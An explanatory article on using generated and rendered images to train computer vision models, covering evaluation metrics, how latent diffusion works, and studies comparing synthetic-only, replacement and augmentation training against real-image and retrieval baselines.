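# Synthetic training data for computer vision: when generated images help and when they harm

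## What is trained, what is added and how the effect is measured

Synthetic training data for computer vision are computer-made images used to train systems that interpret photographs. Their main attraction is cost, since people have to take and label every real photograph. For some subjects, such as landmines or rare diseases, there is also little to photograph. An image generator can produce any number of pictures of almost anything. Adding these pictures to a real dataset sometimes raises a system's accuracy on real photographs and sometimes lowers it, and studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

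A generated image, or synthetic image, comes from a learned generator, a program trained on a large set of pictures to produce new ones. A rendered image comes from a graphics engine that draws a 3D scene, as a video game does. Because the scene file specifies where everything is, the engine can also output an exact label for every pixel. A learned generator has no scene file, so its labels must come from elsewhere. In the survey *AI-Generated Images as Data Sources*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2023) nevertheless say that generated images have a smaller domain gap than rendered ones. A domain gap is a systematic difference between the training images and those the system processes in use.

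The system is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it labelled images, compares each output with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The researchers hold back other labelled images, called the test set, until the end. A network can memorise its training images, so only the test images can show whether it has learned anything general.

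Generated images can bring test images into the training set in altered form. In *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find landmines in drone images. Some of the added training images came from a network that restyles real frames. A restyled copy of a test frame has new colours but the same mines in the same places, so the researchers removed the copies of all 1,320 test frames. They also excluded the original test frames from the restyling network's training.

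### Three tasks and their scores

In classification, the model gives one label to the whole image, such as red fox, labrador or race car. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, which *This Dataset Does Not Exist* (Besnier, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines as the percentage of test images that the model classifies correctly. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct when its true class is among the model's five highest-scoring guesses. If the model ranks "labrador" third for a photograph of a labrador, the image counts as correct for top-5 accuracy but not for top-1.

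Segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel, and the resulting map is called a mask. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) explains that the percentage of correct pixels is a poor measure here because the object of interest may be small. If a tumour covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, a model that marks nothing is still 99% correct. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists overlap measures as the most common alternative, and two of them recur throughout the literature.

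Suppose that the model marks 80 pixels as tumour and that 60 of these are right. It has then raised 20 false alarms and missed 40 pixels of the real tumour. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by everything that either map marks:

IoU = 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) = 0.50

Dice counts the overlap twice, above and below the line:

Dice = (2 × 60) / (2 × 60 + 20 + 40) = 0.67

For a single mask, each score determines the other, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Dice is never lower than IoU, so a Dice score from one paper is not directly comparable with an IoU from another. Averaging over several images breaks this relation, and the two metrics can then rank models differently. For example, if one model has IoUs of 0.20 and 0.82 on two images and another has 0.50 on both, the first has the higher average IoU (0.51 versus 0.50) but the lower average Dice (0.62 versus 0.67).

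When there are several classes, the usual metric is mean IoU (mIoU), which the survey *SAM2 for Image and Video Segmentation* (2025) defines as the IoU of each class, averaged over the classes. For example, a model that scores 0.9 on road, 0.7 on cars and 0.2 on cyclists has an mIoU of 0.6. Cyclists count as much as road in this average, although they fill far fewer pixels, so adding training images of a rare class can change mIoU substantially.

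Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance from the camera at every pixel of a single photograph. Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, point out that the task has no unique answer, because a photograph of a miniature can be identical to one of the full-sized scene. Two scores are common, and *OpenDepth* (2026) gives the formulas for both. Absolute relative error (AbsRel) divides the error at each pixel by the true distance and averages the results, so lower is better. Delta-1 is the share of pixels where the predicted and true distances differ by a factor of less than 1.25, so higher is better.

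Four pixels are enough to show both:

| True distance | Predicted distance | Relative error | Ratio | Within 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.2 m | 0.10 | 1.10 | yes |
| 4 m | 4 m | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 10 m | 9 m | 0.10 | 1.11 | yes |
| 20 m | 30 m | 0.50 | 1.50 | no |

AbsRel is 0.175 and delta-1 is 0.75. If the model had put the last pixel at 60 metres, AbsRel would rise to 0.55 and delta-1 would not change. A few very large errors can therefore make AbsRel much worse while barely affecting delta-1.

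Most evaluations also correct the prediction before scoring it. *OpenDepth* applies one multiplier and one offset to all the predicted inverse distances, chosen to bring the whole prediction as close as possible to the truth. A model that doubles every distance gets perfect scores with this correction, but an AbsRel of 1.0 and a delta-1 of 0 without it. Wu and colleagues warn that two papers may use the same name for scores that differ in this respect. The distances treated as true also contain errors. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a depth model from Apple whose training discards the 10% of pixels with the largest error in every real image, because real measurements are noisy, compared with 1% for computer-made images.

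### How a latent diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

Most of the generators that now supply training images are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, set out the arithmetic. For each training picture the program draws random noise and mixes the two:

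noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

With a = 0.99 the mixture is mostly picture, and with a = 0.01 it is almost entirely noise. The network receives the mixture and a number for the noise level, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. After many millions of these predictions, the network can turn pure noise into a new picture step by step.

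Running a diffusion model on full-size pictures is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that an earlier model needs about five days on one high-end graphics processor to generate 50,000 images, which is a small training set. To reduce the computation, they used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses a picture and the decoder restores it. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers. An encoder that shrinks each side eightfold and keeps four numbers per position reduces this to 16,384. The diffusion model works only on this smaller version, called the latent.

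*BoxDiff* (2023) describes the sequence for Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this type:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt, say "a photo of a red fox", into lists of numbers.
2. The program fills a latent with random noise.
3. The denoising network predicts the noise in the latent, with the prompt's numbers as a second input, and the program removes some of it. This step repeats, often dozens of times.
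4. The decoder turns the finished latent into a picture.

Changing the starting noise produces a different image of a fox from the same prompt. For classification, the prompt also supplies the label, although the image may not show what the prompt names. For segmentation and depth estimation, the prompt doesn't provide a usable label.

The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt acts in the third step. The network makes two predictions each time, one with the prompt and one without, and the program moves the result away from the prediction made without the prompt. The result is w times the prediction with the prompt plus (1 − w) times the prediction without it, where w is the guidance scale (*Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More*, 2025). If the two predictions for one number in the latent are 0.6 and 0.4, a scale of 1 gives 0.6 and a scale of 7.5 gives 1.9. One network can make both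 predictions because its training sometimes omits the condition. Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, omitted it for 10% of their training samples.

Strong guidance produces cleaner pictures that resemble one another more. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the method, reports this trade-off on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Very weak guidance brought the generated set closest to the real one, as measured by FID, a statistic that compares the two sets' features. Strong guidance gave the highest score for how recognisable individual pictures are. The loss of variety may matter a great deal in a training set, though it hardly matters for illustrations. Later work measures quality and variety separately, as density (roughly, how near generated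 images lie to real ones) and coverage (how much of the real variety they reach).

The autoencoder can also lower a classifier's accuracy, even when the picture's content is correct. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, passed the real ImageNet training photographs through the autoencoder of another generator, VQ-VAE-2. The reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals. A classifier trained on them reached 69.90% top-1 accuracy on unaltered photographs, against 73.09% for one trained on the originals. Latent diffusion models compress images fairly lightly, so the drop in accuracy may well be smaller with them, but it need not be zero.

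Newer generators keep most of the overall design but change its components. Many learn a straight path from noise to picture, a method called flow matching, and use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, instead of the older convolutional network. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) does both but still relies on a ready-made autoencoder and text encoders.

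### Training on generated images alone, replacing real ones, or adding to them

Experiments with generated images follow one of three designs. In synthetic-only training, the model learns from generated images alone and is tested on real photographs. In replacement, generated images take the place of some real ones, and the size of the training set stays fixed. In augmentation, generated images are added to the full set of real ones. Each design is compared with the real-only baseline, which is the same model trained in the same way on the real images alone.

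These designs are useful for different practical questions. Synthetic-only training tests whether a model can be trained without real photographs, for instance where privacy law forbids sharing them. Replacement measures how many real photographs synthetic images could have replaced. Augmentation is for people who already have the photographs and want a better model, which is the most common situation and the one where it is easiest to make the model worse without noticing.

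Li and colleagues ran all three on the same test images. Their task was object detection, where the model draws boxes around objects. YOLOv11 and RF-DETR are detectors of different design. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and here counts a box as correct when its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. The extra images were renderings and pictures restyled by a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator, so the numbers do not apply to diffusion models, but the pattern is still instructive.

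| Training images | YOLOv11 | RF-DETR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,756 real | 71.4 | 73.1 |
| 3,227 real and 7,529 rendered (replacement) | 64.2 | 69.8 |
| 10,756 rendered | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| All real plus all computer-made, about 43,000 (augmentation) | 76.3 | 69.8 |

A pool that contained the renderings raised YOLOv11's score by almost five points when the real images were kept, even though the renderings look worthless in the third row. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since both detectors were limited to 50 epochs and an epoch of the large set is four times as long. The same pool lowered RF-DETR's score by 3.3 points, as much as replacing 70% of the real images with renderings did. That drop is hard to reconcile with the advice in the paper's operating guide to "add synthetic imagery freely". The advice is based on scores averaged over both detectors, and the average rises by 0.8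 points because YOLOv11's gain is larger than RF-DETR's loss.

A single diffusion generator can likewise look good in one design and bad in another. Narahari and colleagues trained theirs on images of five-day-old human embryos and tested it with classifiers that grade such embryos. Classifiers trained on 4,000 real images averaged 60.4% accuracy on expansion, one of the three grades. Adding 16,000 generated images raised this to 70.2%, while replacing 40% of the real images with images from the same generator, at the same guidance scale, lowered it to 57.9%. The gain may be inflated, because the generator's training images and the classifiers' test images both came from the clinic's 2022 records, and the generated images may have contained information about the test embryos. Such a leak would raise accuracy in both designs, but accuracy still fell with replacement.

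To isolate the effect of replacing real images with synthetic ones, *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) built eleven equally large training sets from each of three collections, ranging from all real to all synthetic in steps of ten percentage points. It also kept the class balance equal within the real and synthetic parts, so neither size nor class balance could explain a difference. The outcome depends heavily on how hard the task is, and harm is difficult to detect when nearly every mix scores 99%. In *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a classifier had to spot bubbles in laboratory images, with 2,240 images in every training run. Accuracy stayed at 99.17% or higher even when three quarters of the training images were synthetic, and a marked domain gap appeared only when no real images remained.

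In this field, harm means that a model trained with added synthetic images scores lower on real test images than one trained on the real images alone. The term does not cover poor image quality or low scores from training only on synthetic images. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), a detector trained on 86 real photographs averaged 0.691 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding 25% synthetic images lowered the average to 0.633. Both figures are means over four training runs with different random starting points, and their intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Single runs with larger additions scored 0.365 at 100% and 0.567 at 200%. The odd dip at 100% is a reason to distrust any curve based on one run per point.

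A poor score from synthetic-only training does not show that augmentation harms, because a model trained only on generated images misses any variety the generator fails to produce. In augmentation, the real images supply what the generated ones lack, so the generated images only need to add something useful. They could still make the model less accurate, and testing this requires comparing an augmentation run with the real-only baseline.

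### From flipped photographs to adversarial networks

Augmentation is much older than image generators. Its classical form alters real photographs in ways that keep their labels correct, such as mirroring a photograph of a fox. *Enabling Plant Phenotyping in Weedy Environments using Multi-Modal Imagery* (2025) applied a typical set of these edits to its real images: horizontal flips, shifted and rescaled crops, random noise, perspective distortion and colour changes. Such edits take very little computation and rarely make a label wrong, but they cannot add a new subject, such as a different fox, to the dataset.

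A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which is trained against it to distinguish these images from real photographs. By 2018 researchers were using classifiers to evaluate GANs. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) trained a classifier on GAN images and tested it on real ones, and also trained one on real images and tested it on GAN images. Accuracy in the first test falls when the generated images lack variety, while accuracy in the second mostly reflects whether they look realistic.

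Ravuri and Vinyals took the idea to the whole of ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. They replaced every training photograph with an image of the same class from BigGAN-deep, then the leading GAN, and top-1 accuracy on real photographs fell from 73.09% to 42.65%. For balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas it fell to zero. (The drop of 27.9% that Besnier and colleagues quote from this paper is really the relative fall in top-5 accuracy; the abstract swaps the two figures.)

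Ravuri and Vinyals then added the generated images to the real training set, and the ranking reversed. BigGAN has a truncation setting that, like the guidance scale, trades variety for image quality, and lower settings give cleaner but less varied images. A classifier trained only on images from the lowest setting reached 5.11% top-1 accuracy. Yet images from some of the lowest settings were the only ones that helped when added to real data, raising top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 points. Images from the other settings lowered accuracy, including the varied images that had done best alone. Ravuri and Vinyals reason that added images should differ enough from the real ones to help the classifier generalise, but that poor image quality may make it generalise worse. They suggest this may be why the cleaner, less varied images did better as an addition than alone. The evidence for the harm is stronger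 than the evidence for the gain, because two versions of their training procedure agreed only to within 0.4 points, which is more than the gain.

Besnier and colleagues asked how much of the gap between synthetic-only training and training on real images came from careless use of the generator. On ten ImageNet classes, a classifier trained on 13,000 randomly drawn BigGAN images reached 70.6% accuracy on real photographs, against 88.4% for one trained on real images. Accuracy rose to 85.6% when they searched for images that were difficult for the classifier, replaced half of the training set with newly generated ones after every epoch, and adjusted some of the network's internal averages on unlabelled real photographs. When they dropped the search for difficult images and trained for ten times as many epochs, accuracy rose to 88.8%.

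That nominally beats the real images, but the test set held only 500 photographs, so the 0.4-point lead amounts to two of them. The long run also used nearly ten million generated images, and the adjustment on real photographs means the training was not purely synthetic. BigGAN had learned from ImageNet, so it is what was later called a closed-set generator, meaning one trained only on the dataset it is supposed to enlarge. Text-to-image models are open-set generators, which learn from outside data, usually billions of captioned pictures from the web, and can therefore add things the dataset never contained.

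## Images made from a text prompt alone, compared with real ones

The simplest way to use an open-set generator is to download one and train on whatever it produces. This is naive transfer: nobody adapts the generator to the task, filters its pictures or gives some of them more weight than others. To copy ImageNet in this way, a researcher

1. takes the list of class names that comes with the dataset;
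2. turns each name into a prompt, such as "a photo of a labrador" or just "labrador";
3. runs the generator with different starting noise until each class has about as many pictures as the real dataset, roughly 1,300;
4. labels every picture with the class named in its prompt;
5. trains a classifier on the pictures and tests it on real photographs.

Making images from text prompts mostly takes computing time. In *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, Hennicke and colleagues (2024) needed a little over 73 hours on one graphics processor to make 130,000 images with Stable Diffusion, or about two seconds each. Training a classifier on them took another 56 hours.

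### Where the label goes wrong

Using the prompt as a label assumes that the picture shows what the prompt names. *Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) made copies of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion and found several ways this can fail. For example, ImageNet has a class called "papillon", a breed of toy spaniel, but the word is also French for butterfly, and Stable Diffusion generated butterflies. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to label butterflies as papillons and gets no examples of the dog. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Adding either the name of the WordNet parent class ("toy spaniel") or the dictionary definition to the prompt made Stable Diffusion generate dogs instead.

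Other prompts placed the object in a random setting to make the images more varied. Some of the resulting images did not contain the object, so their labels were wrong. The prompt "pirate ship" tended to produce illustrations instead of photographs, which is a domain gap and not strictly a labeling error.

Errors of detail are harder to notice. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, generated pictures of the Airbus A320, which has one engine on each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear. Many of the pictures had the wrong engines or wheels. This hardly matters if the class is "airplane", but if the task is to tell one airliner from another, the label is effectively false. Automatic checks can miss even obvious errors. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images to score how well a picture matches a text, scored three clearly wrong pictures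 of flutes between 0.263 and 0.285. A score of 0.249 was enough to put a real picture in the top 30% for that class.

### Synthetic copies of ImageNet

Sariyildiz and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes and 126,689 training photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from scratch on generated sets of exactly the same size and tested it on real photographs. Trained on the real images, the network reached 87.4% top-1 accuracy. The generated images gave these results:

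| Prompt | Guidance scale 7.5 (default) | Guidance scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 63.5 |
| Class name and parent class | 46.9 | 63.4 |
| Class name and definition | 47.9 | 64.8 |
| Class name, parent class and random setting | 51.5 | 63.1 |

At the default guidance scale, better prompt wording raised the score by up to 8.4 points. Lowering the scale with the same wording raised it by 11.6 to 20.4 points, and after that the wording hardly mattered. Lack of variety therefore seems to have lowered scores much more than ambiguous names did. Adding more images also helped, up to a point. Ten times as many raised the best score from 64.8% to 72.4%, and fifty times as many raised it to 73.3%. With that largest set, 6.3 million generated images, the classifier still scored 14 points below one trained on 126,689 photographs.

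Training on the equal-sized generated set gave 42.9% accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, against 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50 trained on the real images. In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals reached 42.65% with images from BigGAN-deep. The two generated-image figures are not strictly comparable because the training procedures differ, but Stable Diffusion's much better pictures did not obviously make a better training set.

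Generated images did much better when used only to teach the network general features. Researchers test this with linear probing, in which they freeze a trained network and replace its last layer with a new one trained on real, labelled images from the target dataset. The result shows how useful the network's internal description of an image is, regardless of which classes it first learned. Sariyildiz and colleagues did this for ten datasets other than ImageNet. The network trained on generated ImageNet pictures averaged 68.4%, while two published networks trained on the real ImageNet averaged 65.7% and 66.5%. The published networks used other training recipes, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, generated images had a small lead on these datasets, after trailing by 33 points on ImageNet. When the new last layer was trained on real ImageNet photographs, their best network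 reached 70.4% on ImageNet.

### Which layers carry the gap

Hennicke and colleagues tried to find where in the network the deficit arises. They repeated the ImageNet-100 experiment and again got 64.8% with generated images, compared with 87.8% with real ones in their rerun. They then divided the ResNet-50 into 18 layers and trained different layers on different data.

In one series of experiments, researchers trained the network on real photographs, froze the first layers, and reset and retrained the rest on generated images, varying the number of frozen layers. Training on generated images did not harm all layers equally. Keeping up to 14 layers from the real-image network raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, while also keeping layers 15 to 17 added 18.4. The reverse series gave a similar result. With layers 1 to 16 trained on generated images and the last two on real ones, accuracy was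 only 3.5 points below that of a network trained entirely on real images. Training layer 17 on generated images as well lowered accuracy by a further 11.3 points.

Early layers of such a network respond to simple patterns, such as edges, and late layers to more abstract features that separate the classes. Generated images therefore seem almost as good as photographs for learning simple patterns but much worse for learning what distinguishes the classes. This would also explain the linear probing results, since a new last layer trained on real images partly corrects this weakness.

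Generated images can help when real photographs are scarce. Hennicke and colleagues trained the first 16 layers of a network on generated images and the last two on one eighth of the real photographs. Its accuracy was about 7 points lower than that of a network trained on all the real photographs. A network trained from scratch on the same eighth was about 20 points lower.

They also tested simpler explanations for the gap, mostly without success:

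- Flips, crops and other classical augmentation raised both scores equally. The gap was 23 points without augmentation and 23 points with the best set of edits.
- Correcting for differences in average colour and contrast gained about one point.
- Repainting both training sets in the style of paintings, which removes fine texture, left a gap of 25 points. Unrealistic texture is therefore not the main cause.
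- Better prompts may matter a great deal. With a version of Stable Diffusion that takes the CLIP features of a real photograph in place of a text, accuracy rose by 26.3 points to 66.6%. But these features hold more information than any caption could, so this is partly a test of leaking real data into the generated images.

### Help for models that already know a lot

He, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?*, reached a more favourable conclusion, largely because they set an easier task. They started with CLIP, which can classify photographs without any training on the task, an ability called zero-shot classification. CLIP converts the photograph into a list of numbers, does the same for a sentence describing each class, such as "a photo of a labrador", and picks the class whose list is closest to the photograph's. They left CLIP's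 image network unchanged and used generated pictures only to adjust the final classifier.

He and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures per class with GLIDE, a text-to-image diffusion model released before Stable Diffusion. Accuracy rose on all 17 test datasets, by an average of 4.3 points for the smaller of two CLIP models and 2.9 for the larger. The gains varied widely between datasets. The smaller model gained 17.9 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images where its accuracy had been only 37.5%, but 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.01 on a set of food photographs. He and colleagues attributed these differences mainly to how well GLIDE's own training data covered each subject.

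The method refined naive transfer by using a language model to expand the class names into varied sentences and CLIP to remove doubtful pictures. On EuroSAT, pictures made from the bare class names raised accuracy from 37.5% to 45.6%. Using the sentences raised it to 53.3%, and adding the filter and softened labels raised it to 55.4%. Sentences can also reduce accuracy, since they may mention objects from another class. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, they lowered it by up to 0.7 points until the filter removed the worst pictures.

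Freezing CLIP's image network was important. When He and colleagues let training change 92% of the model's parameters, accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 55.4% to 52.1%. They also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, without CLIP, to recognize the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. It reached 28.7% accuracy with 50,000 generated images, about the same as with 9,500 real ones, and adding more generated images brought no improvement.

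Generated images help less when even a few real photographs are available. On EuroSAT, with 16 real photographs per class, mixing in generated images raised accuracy from the real-only baseline of 85.6% to 88.5%. The gain was 2.9 points, compared with 17.9 when there were no real photographs, even though the generator now started from noisy versions of the real ones. The gain shrank in the same way across the eight datasets tested.

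Generated images were more competitive for pretraining, in which a network is trained on a large general dataset before the actual task. Without pretraining, a ResNet-50 scored 78.8% on CIFAR-100. Pretraining on 1.2 million real ImageNet images raised this to 84.5%. The same number of generated images gave 83.9%, and twice as many gave 85.0%. However, the generated images showed CIFAR-100's own classes and the ImageNet images did not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using real images from the effect of using images that suit the task. When He and colleagues generated images from general class names instead and tested object detection, pretraining on 4 million generated images scored 80.7, slightly below the 81.3 from 1.2 million real ones. On CIFAR-100, a small transformer did slightly better with 4 million generated images (88.9%) than with the real ones (88.1%).

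### Sketches, renditions and other unfamiliar test images

The experiments so far mostly replace real images or make up for their absence. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, kept all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and added 1.3 million pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tested the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on four sets that differ from them: sketches, artistic renditions, a newer collection gathered much like ImageNet (ImageNet-V2), and everyday objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet). These are the results for one of their networks, a ResNeXt-50:

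| Training images | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 68.5 | 40.6 |
| Generated | 32.4 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 19.4 |
| Real and generated | 78.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 39.4 |

Doubling the training set did not change the score on ordinary photographs, raised scores by about 15 points on sketches and 14 on renditions, and slightly lowered the other two. Averaged over five network designs, the ObjectNet score rose by about one point. Testing only on ImageNet would therefore miss how much the generated images help with classifying drawings.

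Much of the success comes from the prompts. Bansal and Grover used 80 templates, including some for sketches and renditions, so the generated set included the kinds of pictures found in the test sets. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet-100, they used only the template "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Accuracy on sketches rose from 28.6% to 35.7% with this single template and to 48.4% with all 80, so roughly a third of the improvement came without asking for drawings.

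In the same experiment, DeepAugment, which uses neural networks to distort real photographs, reached 45.2% on sketches, nearly as much as Stable Diffusion, without using a text-to-image model. A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet reached 27.9%, no better than the real images alone. Its training data presumably included few sketches, whereas Stable Diffusion's included a great many from the web. If the useful knowledge comes from those web sketches, an obvious alternative is to train on them directly.

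### How StableRep and SynCLR got strong results

The strongest case for generated images comes from two methods for learning general features. *StableRep* (2023) introduced the main idea of generating several images from the same caption and training a network to recognise that they belong together. Such groups are rare in real data because most photographs on the web have a unique caption, but a generator can easily produce them by changing the starting noise.

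The network turns each picture into a list of numbers. For one picture, the program computes its similarity to many other pictures and converts these similarities into shares q that add up to 1. The target shares p are equal for all pictures from the same caption and zero for the rest. Training then reduces

loss = −Σ p × log q

Suppose two of four candidate images share the caption, so the target probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. A network that cannot tell the images apart assigns 0.25 to each, and the loss is 1.39. If it assigns 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.92. The lowest possible loss is 0.69, when both matching images get 0.5. No class labels are needed, because the images are grouped by caption.

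*StableRep* learned better features from images generated from captions than CLIP learned from the real images with the same captions. When *StableRep* also trained on the text of the captions, it reached higher accuracy with 20 million generated images than CLIP did with 50 million real ones.

StableRep still used captions written by people. In *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) introduced SynCLR, which replaced these with synthetic captions. A language model, Llama 2, generated 150 million captions from a list of concepts, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated four images for each at a low guidance scale of 2.5, for a total of 600 million images. Training combined StableRep's loss with several established techniques, including one in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image.

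The table gives linear probing accuracy for models of the same size class. DINO v2 was trained on 142 million selected real images without captions.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet | Average of nine other datasets | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million real | 80.2 | 85.7 | 59.5 |
| DINO v2 | 142 million real | 83.9 | 89.0 | 79.4 |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.7 | 89.0 | 81.7 |

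SynCLR also came close to DINO v2 in segmentation, with an mIoU of 54.3 against 54.4 on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes. Its main training used no photographs, although the last layer in linear probing did learn from real labelled images.

The choice of concepts helps to explain these results. Tian and colleagues built their list from the class names of existing datasets, including nearly all the classes in the test datasets. They sampled some classes more often, including those for aircraft and cars, and suggest this as a possible reason for SynCLR's lead in those two categories. DINO v2's creators had also selected training images to resemble the test datasets, whereas CLIP was trained on a general collection. The order changed on six datasets whose classes were not on the list, where CLIP averaged 78.9%, SynCLR 77.6% and DINO v2 76.1%. Most of CLIP's lead came from a single dataset,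 Country211.

### What the data processing inequality implies

One of SynCLR's results suggests that, surprisingly, images derived from LAION-2B can be better training data than LAION-2B itself. Stable Diffusion, which generated SynCLR's images, was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. After further training on ImageNet, the larger SynCLR model reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for an open copy of CLIP trained directly on LAION-2B.

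Geng and colleagues call this surprising because of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let W be the facts that a model should learn, for example what each type of aircraft looks like. Let D be a dataset and S anything computed from D, with or without random noise, but without another look at the world. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Sharpening a blurred photograph can make a number plate look crisp, but it cannot recover digits that the photograph did not record. In the same way, if a generator's numbers come only from LAION-2B and its pictures come only from those numbers and noise, the pictures cannot contain facts about aircraft that LAION-2B lacks.

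The theorem also shows how open-set and closed-set generators differ. Suppose a user already has a real dataset R. Pictures from a closed-set generator are computed from R, so R and the pictures together contain exactly as much information about W as R alone. The pictures could still improve training, but only by presenting the information in R in a more useful form. This limit does not apply to pictures from an open-set generator.

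The inequality limits the information in generated images, but a network with limited training time does not extract all the information in its training data, so training on generated images need not give lower accuracy. A telephone directory in random order contains the same numbers as one in alphabetical order, but is much harder to use. Likewise, a network may learn more about aircraft from a hundred thousand pictures of aircraft than from two billion pictures of all kinds of things.

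The argument also does not show that generated images are less useful than real images selected from LAION-2B. The selection is computed from LAION-2B too, so the same limit applies to it, and only an experiment can show which is more useful. Finally, D has to include everything that shaped the pictures. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a different collection of 400 million images, and SynCLR's captions came from a language model. The pictures could therefore contain a little information that LAION-2B does not.

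### The retrieval baseline

Geng and colleagues argue that comparisons like SynCLR's don't isolate the effect of using synthetic images, because the generated images are chosen for the task while the real images are a general collection. A fair comparison would use a retrieval baseline, which trains on relevant real images found in the generator's own training data.

They tested this on five classification datasets. For the generated set, Llama 2 wrote captions from the class names, as in SynCLR, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from them. For the retrieved set, they searched LAION-2B either for every image whose caption contained a class name, such as "Cessna 172", or for the images or captions closest to the class name according to CLIP. The second method suits classes that captions rarely mention, such as "lined texture". They removed copies of test images from the retrieved set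 and kept only the 30% of each set that best matched the class name. This filter should make the generated set somewhat better than naive transfer would give.

Each set then served to fine-tune the same model, a CLIP already trained on LAION-2B. On FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of aircraft photographs sorted by model, linear probing gave these accuracies:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
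| None | 64.9 |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7 |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7 |
| 500,000 generated | about 72 |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72 |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7 |

On Aircraft, adding more generated images kept improving results, but one retrieved image helped as much as about 33 generated ones. Earlier work had found generated images most promising on this same dataset. The retrieved images can have contained little new information for this model, which had already trained on LAION-2B. Their value must come largely from concentrating on the right subject with the right labels, which supports the view that much of SynCLR's lead came from targeting.

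Generated images compared less well with retrieved ones on zero-shot accuracy, which is measured using the fine-tuned model directly, without a new last layer. The models fine-tuned on 15,000 retrieved and 500,000 generated aircraft images were equal in linear probing, but their zero-shot accuracies were 39.5% and 28.9%. On ImageNet, Stanford Cars and Flowers102 (a dataset of flower species), fine-tuning on generated images could reduce zero-shot accuracy below that of the original model, and larger generated sets lowered it further. Retrieved images raised accuracy or left it unchanged on all five datasets. On the fifth, a set of textures, 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but adding more lowered it again.

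To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This kept the content of the photographs but introduced the generator's typical flaws, such as blurred edges. Even the weakest treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, while ImageNet accuracy fell only when the treatment was fairly strong. Heavily treated photographs were still much better training images than pictures generated from text. The gap therefore comes partly from these flaws and partly from wrong content, such as the misplaced engines. This fits the layer experiments of Hennicke and colleagues, in which models failed to learn from generated images what separates the classes.

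When the researchers added generated aircraft images to all 139,000 retrieved ones, accuracy fell significantly below what the retrieved images achieved alone. This counts as harm in the sense used for augmentation, and the baseline was a large, relevant set of real images.

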